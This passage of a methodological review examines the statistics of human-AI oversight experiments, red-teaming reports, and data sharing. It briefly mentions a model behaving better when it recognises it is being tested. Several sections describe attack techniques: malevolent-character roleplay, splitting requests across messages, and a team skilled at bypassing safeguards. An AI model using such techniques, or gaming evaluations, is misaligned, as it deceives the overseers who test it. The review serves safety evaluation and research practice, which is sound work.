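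### Doctors who trusted the AI too little

Professionals may rely too little on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers. In a 2023 study of radiologists, AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same images.

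A single summary such as "people trust AI too much" can be badly misleading. The COVID-19 judges followed an adviser that was wrong half of the time, while the doctors in the GPT-4 trial apparently ignored one that was nearly always better than they were. An experiment that measures only trust, or only final accuracy, would not show which mistake people were making.

### The meta-analysis and its update

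Vaccaro and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, for the AI alone and for the two together, and found 106 in 74 papers. AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The update covers only generative AI and, unlike the original, includes experiments that never tested the AI alone.

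| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (pair against person) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (pair against the better of the two) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results used to estimate synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Bias test for augmentation | p = 0.002 | p < 0.001 |
| Bias test for synergy | p = 0.44 | p = 0.10 |

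The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The two sets of studies gave reassuringly similar results, even though they barely overlap and mostly cover different kinds of AI.

Egger's regression, the bias test, checks whether small, imprecise experiments report larger effects than precise ones. This happens when researchers leave small studies with disappointing results unpublished, though small studies can also differ in other ways. Both meta-analyses found this pattern for augmentation, so 0.64 and 0.53 are probably too high. In the update, a second method that tries to fill in missing studies added none, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this does not rule out bias.

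Neither meta-analysis found clear signs of bias in the synergy results. Vaccaro and colleagues also argue convincingly that publication bias could hardly explain why human-AI pairs lose on average, since journals would prefer to publish studies in which the pair wins. The comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because the better of two measured scores tends to be one that chance has raised. But if a person and an AI are equally good, and 50 people take the test alone, this lowers the estimate by only about 0.06.

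The best-known finding about when human-AI pairs succeed is less well supported because it was not preregistered. In the 2024 data, pairs showed synergy when people were better than the AI (0.46) and a loss when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments that fits this pattern, people scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The supplement marks which comparisons the team had preregistered, but the abstract presents this one beside the planned results without a label. The difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the suggested explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

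According to the peer-review file, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, which reviewers saw in May 2023, covered 25 papers and found little benefit from combining people with AI. The search for the 74 papers took place that July, so despite its preregistered protocol, the team already had a good idea of what it was likely to find. This is normal in a meta-analysis, because the studies already exist, but it makes preregistration a weaker guarantee than it would be for a new experiment.

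### Whether feedback would rescue the average

Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers and offered a more optimistic explanation for the missing synergy. Only ten of the studies gave any participants the right answer after each question. Participants without this feedback had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. After adjustment for publication bias, the estimated synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it.

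The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The data are only 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The result is stronger for studies in which the AI also explained its answers, but only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback. No study randomly assigned feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

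Findings about AI explanations show how unstable this kind of result can be. A planned comparison in the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. An exploratory comparison in the 2026 update found that they were associated with larger gains for people. According to Berger and colleagues, explanations help when combined with feedback and hurt without it. All three findings could be true, since the studies and outcomes differ, but a designer could cite a meta-analysis in support of any one of them.

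Feedback is also hardest to give where oversight matters most. A supervisor checking work beyond their own ability often never learns the right answer, or learns it only after something has gone wrong. Training supervisors on older cases with known answers might help, if the AI makes similar mistakes on the new ones.

### Psychology's old faults

Collins thinks that experiments on people and AI repeat the mistakes psychologists made before the mid-2010s: weak theory, small samples, flexible analysis and missing data. When Collins asked researchers for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, often with an offer of help. Most of these researchers seemed to work in economics, management or business schools. Most of the others never replied, and computer scientists were the least likely to reply. Major conferences in the field encouraged authors to share such material but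 didn't require it, so authors who preferred not to share had no reason to change.

Registration and reporting varied across the experiments on oversight. In the next table, "none reported" means that the description of the method mentions no plan or dataset, though one may still exist.

| Study | Preregistration | Primary outcome | Reason for sample size | Model version | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
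| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Yes, with declared changes | Key test named, among eight main hypotheses | 85% power for a small effect | Dated version | None reported |
| Rahman and colleagues | None reported | None reported | None reported | GPT-4o, no date | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | None reported | Accuracy after the session | 80% power for a medium effect | Claude Opus 4.5, no date | Yes |
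| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Synergy | All eligible studies | Not applicable | Yes |
| Berger and colleagues | None reported | Synergy | All eligible studies | Not applicable | Yes |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Augmentation and synergy | All eligible studies | Lists the models that did the review | Yes |

These papers do much better on open data than Collins's estimate of under 10% for the wider field, but they are a handful of prominent studies and so are weak evidence about the typical paper. The 2024 meta-analysis offers some support for the complaint. Its team often had to calculate standard deviations from other statistics, ask researchers for missing numbers or measure points on published graphs, and it dropped studies when that failed.

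A tick in the table can also make a study look better than it is. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people in total to test whether debate and the other methods worked differently for people with right and wrong prior beliefs. That calculation does not show that 92 people were enough to compare debate with consultancy. A blank does not mean that a result is wrong. Rahman and colleagues shared their data and code, so anyone who suspects that the result depends on a particular analysis can try others.

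The update found the same overall pattern as the 2024 meta-analysis, even though the technology had changed almost completely. Defenders of the field could reasonably cite this agreement as evidence that its main results have held up. It is good evidence for the lack of synergy but poor evidence for the size of the augmentation effect, because both estimates could be too high if researchers keep leaving disappointing studies unpublished.

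Another possible defence against bad ideas is testing them with real users. Collins expects that few people will repeat experiments that need custom software, but that companies will test the ideas on their own products and drop whatever doesn't work. That may be enough for a shopping assistant, whose designers can measure sales within days. But it is a bad way to find out whether a safety reviewer misses one dangerous answer in a thousand, because the reviewer's failures are by definition those nobody noticed.

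### Findings that stricter practice could change

The benefit from AI help would probably shrink if the experiments were replicated. In the replication project by Tyner and colleagues, the median effect fell to two-fifths of the original. A similar fall would lower the latest augmentation estimate from 0.53 to about 0.2, so people would still do better with AI than without it.

The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain. The two recent experiments both found this advantage, but Rahman and colleagues had only 68 judges, and repeated answers from one person provide less information than answers from different people. If each person had one session and expected accuracy were 70% after debate and 60% after consultancy, a new experiment would need about 350 people in each group for 80% power. Researchers could afford to recruit that many people online, and could specify in advance,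 in a dated plan, whether the main result is final accuracy, the change from the first answer or the share of wrong arguments that people reject.

Claims about what makes a human-AI pair work well, such as explanations, feedback or dividing up the task, are the most likely to change. Almost all of them come from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features in the update without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the differences as hypotheses for future experiments. Researchers could test the effect of feedback directly by giving it to a random half of their participants.

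Stricter registration and reporting would probably make little difference to Recchia and colleagues' main result, which came from a planned test and went against the prediction. The finding that people and AI show no synergy on average also looks fairly safe for the kinds of task studied so far. But about 90% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number, so even perfect registration would not show whether the finding holds for someone supervising an AI agent through a week of work.

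## Red-teaming reports and what a trial standard can ask of them

In uplift and oversight experiments, researchers usually give people a set task and compare results between groups. Red-teaming seldom has a set task or a comparison group, and Paskov and colleagues note that it often lacks the structure needed to estimate an AI system's causal effect. It can still provide strong evidence, depending on what the report claims.

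A report may claim that a failure exists, meaning that some input makes the model do something it shouldn't. One documented, reproducible case proves this, even if the tester first tried a thousand other inputs without a plan. A report may instead claim that failures are rare or absent. To support that, testers need a sampling plan that sets out what kinds of attempts they will make, how they will choose them and how many there will be.

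Existence claims still need careful wording. A tester can show that a model gave dangerous-looking instructions without showing that they work, or that they add anything to what a search engine would find. Automated scoring can also produce false alarms, about 100 in every 10,000 harmless answers if the scoring program wrongly flags 1% of them. Someone with the right expertise should therefore check each reported failure.

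### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and find no failures. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make it less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts. Drug-safety analysts use it when a side effect never appears in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

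| True failure rate | Chance that 300 attempts find nothing | Attempts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 299,572 |

The last column comes from Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). A bound of 1% may be good enough for rude replies, but it is far too high for help with a weapon, since a million requests could still produce 10,000 failures. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

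The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 ideas, each worded ten ways. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each set of ten, the prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

Even a correct bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Similarly, medical trials find substantially more side effects when researchers actively look for them, for instance with a checklist (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*), so readers have to ask how hard the researchers looked. For AI, it's also unclear what the attempts should resemble. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But attackers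 aren't ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

### When each attempt depends on the last

When a model hesitates or gives a partial answer, a skilled tester presses harder at that point. This adaptive search makes red-teaming useful. *CART* (2026) compared adaptive and fixed tests and found that their results differed most where the fixed tests had turned up almost no failures.

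The usual calculation is also wrong when attempts aren't independent. Suppose three teams each make 100 attempts, learning as they go, and none finds a failure. Treating these as 300 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Kaur argues that each team's whole campaign is one trial, so there were only three. If each campaign had a 63% chance of finding a failure, all three would still find nothing about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such team would succeed is 63%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 separate teams that all found nothing.

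Testers can also distort a failure rate by choosing when to stop. Suppose attempts are independent, the true failure rate is 1%, and each team stops at its first failure. If every team reports one failure divided by its number of attempts, the average reported rate will be about 4.7%, because teams that find a failure early report rates far above 1%. A statistician can correct for this only if the report states when and why testing stopped.

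A red-teaming campaign that finds no failure can still be better evidence than a large fixed test. Suppose a team would find a failure in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value. But if the team would also find a failure in 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall by only a third. To estimate how often the team would find a failure in a dangerous model, developers can try the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often testers caught them. This check can also mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

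### RAND's "red-team study"

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) calls its RAND study a red-team study because the participants played attackers, but its design was closer to that of a small randomised trial of human uplift. The main comparison involved 12 three-person teams and four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team could use only the internet, and two could also use a language model from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight experts then scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

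Plans from the teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64), and the experts judged none of the 12 plans good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models' abilities, but 12 teams are too few to support this absence claim. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to 0.8 points better.

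The RAND report says that the sample could have detected a difference of about one point, but this appears to be the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. If AI had truly made plans one point better, the study would have had only about a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. Later, the report says more carefully that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

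The researchers also changed the study partway through, adding a team skilled at getting past the models' safeguards after seeing other teams struggle to do so. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 in the study (two other extra teams had little experience of biology or language models). Mouton and colleagues sensibly left this team out of the main comparison because it had started late and only four experts had scored its plan. Including it would have raised the AI group's average from 3.30 to 3.52, which was also the internet-only group's average.

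Adding a team like this is normal in red-teaming, but in a trial it makes the result hard to interpret. The result shows that a team with AI could write a better plan than the others, but not that AI was the reason. Mouton and colleagues credit the team's careful reading of scientific papers, but nobody can check that explanation because there was no equally skilled team without AI. Walsh also criticised RAND for not naming the two models. RAND had wanted to avoid giving a misleading impression of any particular product, but without the names other researchers can't repeat the study.

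### Anthropic's crowd-workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports an exercise much closer to ordinary red-teaming. Anthropic paid 324 crowd-workers to make chatbots "behave badly", and they made 38,961 attacks. The company randomly assigned the workers to models with different safety measures and did not tell them which model they had. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

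Random assignment makes it fair to compare the models, but the result depended on the outcome measure. Among the models trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack according to an automated harmlessness score, but size made no clear difference in the testers' own ratings. The abstract reports the first result. However, Anthropic had trained these models to score well on the same automated measure, so their better scores were partly a result of the training method. This is a good reason to name a primary outcome in advance, and to choose one that the developer hasn't used in training.

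People also disagreed about what counted as success. Reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, and their agreement with the original testers on whether each had worked was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attacks also weren't independent, since about 50 people made 80% of them and some reused the same template with a few words changed.

The exercise also shows that a zero-failure bound can badly mislead. Anthropic's staff found they could get harmful answers from a model trained on human feedback by asking it to play a malevolent character. Testers made 7,871 attacks on such models, and the published data contain no successful attack of this kind. The rule of three would put the rate of these failures below about one in 2,600. That might be true of the attacks crowd-workers thought of, but it is almost no guide to what someone who knew the trick could do.

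Both reports answer most of the basic questions a reader would have:

| | RAND, 2024 | Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | 15 small teams, most with some experience of biology and AI | 324 US crowd-workers, with unknown expertise in dangerous subjects |
| Time | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | Mostly one to four exchanges per conversation |
| Access and safeguards | Two unnamed chatbots, safeguards on | Chatbots with little or no protection, and others with stronger safety measures |
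| Scoring | Experts, on a nine-point scale | Testers' own ratings and an automated score |
| Attempts | 15 plans | 38,961 attacks |
| When testing stopped | At a deadline, with one team added late | Varied by model, with extra attacks on one to supply training data |

### What developers' reports leave out

Many developers' reports seem to give less detail. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and attempts. None of the nine documents reported how closely related the attempts were.

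Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an early model, failed on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Users would want to know the share of answers that were harmful, since answers are what they receive. If a failure means that at least one of the five answers was harmful, that share could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

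Averaging ratings can also hide important results. The three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply, with two getting specialist-level help and one not. If the question is whether the model can give such help, averaging their ratings would be a mistake because it would obscure the two successes. Readers would still want to know whether all three chemists had similar tasks, skills and time.

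A red-teaming report should state whether the model's safeguards were on during testing, and ideally give results with and without them. McCaslin and colleagues, whose reporting standard covers benchmarks but not red-teaming, warn that a model tested only with its safeguards on may look less dangerous than it will once someone bypasses them.

Red-teaming reports also often omit the instructions given to testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some reports included the full instructions, including one from the UK AI Security Institute. Others withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

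Feffer and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by having a language model attack itself and four other models under 45 sets of instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. This last comparison is weak because the instructions came from only five templates, which also differed in other ways. The study also didn't include human attackers. Still, a developer that reports few failures of a particular kind should at least say whether it asked anyone to look for them.

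Scoring is no more consistent. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of 76 red-teaming papers gave no definition of harm. They then applied eight scoring methods to the same set of answers from two older models. One method gave failure rates of 4.4% for the first model and 1.9% for the second. Another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it counted refusals that mentioned bombs as failures. A researcher who labelled every answer by hand put the rates at 4.2% and 5.0%, which suggests that the models were about equally safe.

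Success rates from different reports may not be comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken some of these comparisons to comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. For example, one report may count each attempt separately, while another counts a request as a success if any of 50 attempts works. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the first report will give a rate of 1% and the second about 39% for the same model.

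Nobody seems to have reviewed the red-teaming sections of recent model reports item by item, as Reed and colleagues did for benchmarks. The six questions in the table above would be a reasonable starting point for both developers and government institutes.

### What testers can fix in advance

Several trial practices transfer easily. Before testing begins, a team can set a stopping rule, write down what will count as a success, and state which result would change the developer's decision. A short plan might read:

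> Six testers with security experience will each have 40 hours with the model, first with its safeguards on and then with them off. Testing will end after 40 hours, whether or not anyone succeeds. Two outside experts will score every reported success without knowing which version produced it. If they can reproduce a complete, working answer from the protected version in at least three of five tries, we will delay the release.

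This leaves the testers free to try anything, but it prevents the developer from ending the search early or deciding afterwards that a worrying answer was incomplete.

Wan and colleagues recommend checking an automated scorer against a small sample that people have labelled, and reporting the scorer's exact instructions and cutoff. Changing the cutoff alone can greatly change the measured failure rate. In their experiment, one scorer rated answers from 1 to 5. Counting a 3 or above as a failure gave a failure rate of 4.6%, while counting only a 5 gave 1.3%.

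The fixed protocol of a drug trial doesn't suit red-teaming. In a trial, everyone in a group should get the same treatment, and researchers shouldn't change it because of how one patient responds. But a red-teamer has to respond to what the model just did. If a plan listed every prompt beforehand, the exercise would become a benchmark and lose the adaptive search that finds hidden failures.

### Proposed standards and the fear of blunting discovery

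Some proposals would mainly help people report failures they have found. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a way to pass reports to every company whose model may share the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes adopting the "rules of engagement" used in cybersecurity, in which testers and the company agree on the scope, the threats to imitate, and what the testers will hand over.

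Other proposals concern what readers can conclude when testers find little or nothing. Kaur wants developers to register the harms they will test for, the failure rates they hope to detect, how they will sample and how they will decide. They would then fill in a 22-item template for each type of harm. Kaur says developers already have the data for it. This seems optimistic, since one item is how often the procedure would find a failure in an acceptable model, and Kaur admits that this is hard to estimate. Developers could start with simpler items, such as the number of independent attempts, the number of failures and the upper bound.

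*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests specifying the expertise, size, time and access of red teams that test an AI company's own security. It warns that some organisations may reject requirements that are too rigid.

Mouton and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that real attacks often differ from the ones people predict, so a highly standardised exercise will protect against a short list of threats and miss the rest. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions loose for a similar reason, to encourage creativity. But their testers made no attacks involving computer code, although the models' training data included some code. Simulations by Feffer and colleagues partly support the objection. Naming a narrower harm reduced the success rate for physical harms and for threats to people's autonomy, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harms.

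The objection is convincing against a single, fully scripted exercise, but developers can avoid most of the problem by separating exploratory and confirmatory phases. In the first phase, testers search freely and keep a log. Suppose they find that a model drops its safeguards when a request is split across several messages. This proves that a failure exists, and the developer tries to fix it. Before the second phase, the developer commits to a scoring rule, a number of attempts and the result that would count as a successful repair. New testers then write 300 requests of the same kind, none of which were used to design the fix. If none of the 300 gets past the safeguards, and they are varied enough to count as independent, the developer can say that this kind of attack now works less than about 1% of the time.

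The second phase reveals little about attacks nobody has thought of. Kaur suggests testing the model on types of attack the developer hasn't seen, which would help show whether a repair works more widely. Developers could also repeat the free search with new teams, but that soon becomes expensive. At the RAND teams' limit of 240 hours each, the 29 unsuccessful campaigns needed for a 10% bound would take nearly 7,000 hours. Automated attackers could run the campaigns for much less, but the bound would then apply to attackers like them and not to skilled people. Until someone pays for that many human campaigns, a developer whose testers find nothing should report who looked, for how long and with what access, rather than claim that the danger is absent.

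## Sharing data from safety experiments

Readers of a red-teaming report can rarely check how testers scored the attacks, because they cannot read the conversations. Readers of an uplift or oversight experiment have a similar problem if they see only averages. Researchers can share four things, each of which lets outsiders do something different:

| What researchers share | Example from an uplift trial | What outsiders can do with it |
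|---|---|---|
| Materials | Task instructions, prompts, scoring rules | Run the study again with new people |
| Code | The program that turns raw scores into results | See exactly what the analysts did |
| Group results | 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI, 5 of 76 without | Recalculate simple tests and combine studies |
| Participant-level data | Each person's group, scores and chat log | Rerun the analysis, try others and look for errors |

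Kelly and colleagues distinguish three ways of repeating research. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, robust if other reasonable analyses of those data support it, and replicable if a new study finds it again with new data. Outsiders usually need participant-level data to check reproducibility and robustness, and having the code makes checking reproducibility much easier. To replicate a study, they need its materials but can collect their own data. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that the three are almost uncorrelated, so a finding that reproduces perfectly may still fail with new participants, as about half of social science findings do.

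Chat logs and attack transcripts are participant-level data, but they also record what the model wrote, so they are especially valuable once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model.

### What outsiders found when they checked

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They searched each paper and the web, then emailed the author for anything missing. They obtained authors' data for 144 of the 600 (24.0%).

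This is discouraging for anyone who relies on data being "available on request". It is an imperfect test of such promises, because many of the authors may never have made one and some of the papers were about a decade old. But Collins also had little success when asking human-AI interaction researchers for their files. Authors can avoid the problem by depositing the data when they publish.

The team tested 143 of the available datasets, including some that it had rebuilt from original sources. It reproduced 53.6% of the papers precisely and 73.5% at least approximately, which meant getting within 15% of the original figures and within 0.05 of the original p-values. The accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, shows how much the result depended on what authors shared:

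| What the analysts had | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources | 11% | 38% |

Failed reproductions and missing data both leave readers unsure whether the original result was right. A failed reproduction does not prove the original wrong, since the analyst may have misunderstood a vague description of the method. The team could confirm only 17.5% of all 600 papers.

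Journ
als' rules seem to affect whether researchers share data. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals with no sharing policy, and for 66% to 100% of papers in journals with one. This comparison was exploratory, and most of the stricter journals were in economics and political science, where researchers may have been more willing to share anyway.

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced about 85% of the results, which is probably close to the best that current practice achieves. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Some errors were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated records or a mislabeled main treatment.

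Rerunning the code would not reveal errors like these, because it would repeat them. Someone has to read the code, and the teams spent an average of 13 working days on each study. They probably still missed some errors, since only about 30% of the papers came with both raw data and the code used to clean them. If uplift studies had errors at the same rate, about two of the nine public evaluations on Vaccaro and colleagues' list would contain one. Most trials need simpler analyses than these economics papers did, but errors can also enter in other ways, such as in the scoring of written answers.

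Shared code can also be hard to use. Researchers who examined nearly 4,000 medical prediction studies found gaps in the information others would need to scrutinise or reuse them, as Bwiza Gihana Deborah (2026) reports in *AI helps researchers investigate how thousands of medical studies share code*. CONSORT requires medical papers to include a statement about data and code, but this does not guarantee that the files are complete.

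### Different analyses of the same data

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 studies. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or an unclear one in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Effect sizes were much less consistent, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 43% more than 0.2 away.

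Differences of this size matter when a safety claim depends on a limit. In the earlier equivalence test example, the trial with 100 people per group ruled out a worrying uplift of 1 point because the upper end of its interval was 0.87. If another reasonable analysis raised the estimate by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.2 points, the upper end would be 1.07, and the developer could no longer rule out that uplift.

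Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found that 72% of significant results stayed significant and in the same direction when their teams changed the analysis. The figure fell to 45% when the teams changed how they measured the outcome, though that estimate comes from only 96 tests. This drop is another reason to fix the scoring rule in advance.

Reanalysts can be biased too. A developer could search a critic's data for an analysis in which the uplift disappears, and a critic could do the reverse with a developer's data. Miske and colleagues had their teams preregister how they would judge success. Anyone reanalysing a contested safety study should do the same, or report every analysis they tried.

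### The MIT paper on AI and scientific discovery

In November 2024, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed materials company. Supposedly, the company had introduced an AI tool in a randomised trial, and scientists with the tool had discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The paper became famous before any journal published it, and was cited in testimony to Congress.

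*Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) said the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT kept the outcome of its internal review confidential. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, The Wall Street Journal, November 2025) reported that the student had admitted to classmates that he faked a data-use agreement. He maintained that the data came from a real company. Corning and 3M, which outsiders had suspected of being the source, both said they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him.

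Public data and code might not have exposed the problem. If someone invents a dataset and analyses it correctly, the results will reproduce perfectly. They may also look unusually robust, because whoever invents the data can choose how much noise to include.

Raw records would have been harder to fake convincingly, because real company files contain gaps, corrections and records of staff who leave halfway through. Dugan and Lahart also found that the number of research teams fell from 421 in one draft to 221 in another five months later. Anyone with the data behind both drafts could have asked what happened to the other 200 teams.

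Only the company could have confirmed that the experiment took place. Miske and colleagues suggest that researchers who use private data explain how they got permission, so that others can follow the same steps. In this case, a reviewer who knew the company's name might have been able to confirm the experiment with one email.

Some warning signs were visible without any data. The computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to the student's professors in January 2025, partly because the tool sounded too good to have existed at its supposed date. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, points out that few companies employ so many scientists on such different materials, and argues that the paper's measure of novelty made little sense when applied to both metals and polymers. The post appeared after MIT's announcement, when the faults were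 easier to see, but it shows why a study needs reviewers who understand both its subject and its statistics.

An uplift study run inside an AI company poses a similar problem, because outsiders usually cannot contact the participants or see the original records. A published spreadsheet would not show them where its numbers came from. An independent checker could compare a random sample of entries with the original logs and recordings. If 5% of the entries were false, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry.

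### What safety researchers release now

The amount of data that researchers share varies widely. The data from METR's trials and the two recent debate experiments are public. The attacks by Anthropic's crowd-workers are also public, so outsiders can search them for a particular trick and see how often it worked. RAND published its teams' scores, but Anthropic gave none for its 2026 trial with chemists.

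Uplift studies can collect a lot of information. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues recorded participants' chat logs and search histories throughout the eight weeks. People in the AI group wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

These summaries don't show why heavy users did worse. Heavy users may have asked poor questions or received bad advice, or they may have turned to the model because they were already struggling. Someone would have to read the logs to find out.

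But outsiders could rerun most of the planned tests and try alternative analyses without the logs. They could use a table with one row for each of the 153 participants, giving the person's group, attendance and result on each task. The table would contain nothing that helps anyone make a virus, so a developer that withholds dangerous text can still release most of the numbers.

### Protecting participants

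Removing names may not be enough to make participants anonymous. In a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, a classmate might recognise someone from their age, degree subject and choice of morning or afternoon session. Chat logs are even riskier because people mention their work or upload photographs.

Researchers can replace exact ages with age bands and leave out details such as degree subject, but outsiders then cannot test whether, for example, biology students benefited more than others.

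Cleaning chat logs takes much longer. At 23 prompts a day, the 77 people in Active Site's AI group would have written roughly 65,000 prompts over the trial. If a reviewer spent one minute on each prompt and its answer, the job would take about 1,100 hours. Software could do a first pass, but a person would still need to check the doubtful cases. It would be less work to publish a random sample of cleaned logs and keep the rest under controlled access.

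Under controlled access, approved researchers analyse the records in a secure place and take away only results that don't identify anyone. Miske and colleagues note that the American Economic Association's journals have used data-use agreements to check findings based on confidential data. This protects participants without removing detail from the data, but applications take time and fewer people will examine the data. The data's owner might also refuse access to its critics, so someone else should decide who gets it.

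Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in the real ones. Outsiders can use them to check whether the code runs and, if the imitation is good enough, to reproduce the main results, but they are a poor basis for new analyses. If the synthetic records do not preserve the link between biology experience and success, for example, an analysis that adjusts for experience will give the wrong answer. Synthetic data are also useless for detecting fraud, since every record is invented.

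Researchers should ask participants for permission to share their records before the study begins. Tracing participants afterwards is slow, and those who agree may differ from those who don't.

### Dangerous details and company secrets

Chat logs from uplift studies in biology are also risky to share, because a successful participant's log could serve as a set of instructions. If the safety filters were off, as in the Active Site trial, the log may include details that the filters would block in the public version of the model.

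The remedy that McCaslin and colleagues recommend is an attestation, a published statement from an independent body that has seen the withheld details. Its value depends on what it covers. "We reviewed the study and found it sound" would tell readers very little. A better one might read:

> The developer gave us the plans written by all 150 participants. We rescored 40 of them without knowing who had used AI, and agreed with the developer's pass or fail decision on 37. We reran the code and obtained the published results. The public version leaves out two laboratory methods, and neither omission changes the conclusions. The developer did not choose our reviewers and could not edit this statement.

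Readers would still have only one group's judgment, whereas anyone can check public data for mistakes. The reviewers would also need security clearance or something like it, and knowledge of both biology and statistics. Few people have all of these, and their time is expensive.

Boards that decide what the public may see should also be independent, so they should not include people who represent the companies whose models are being tested. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and authorised its release. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, and one of those funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI developers. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design, and the published result was not a clear success for anyone, but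 the board should still have excluded the industry body's representative.

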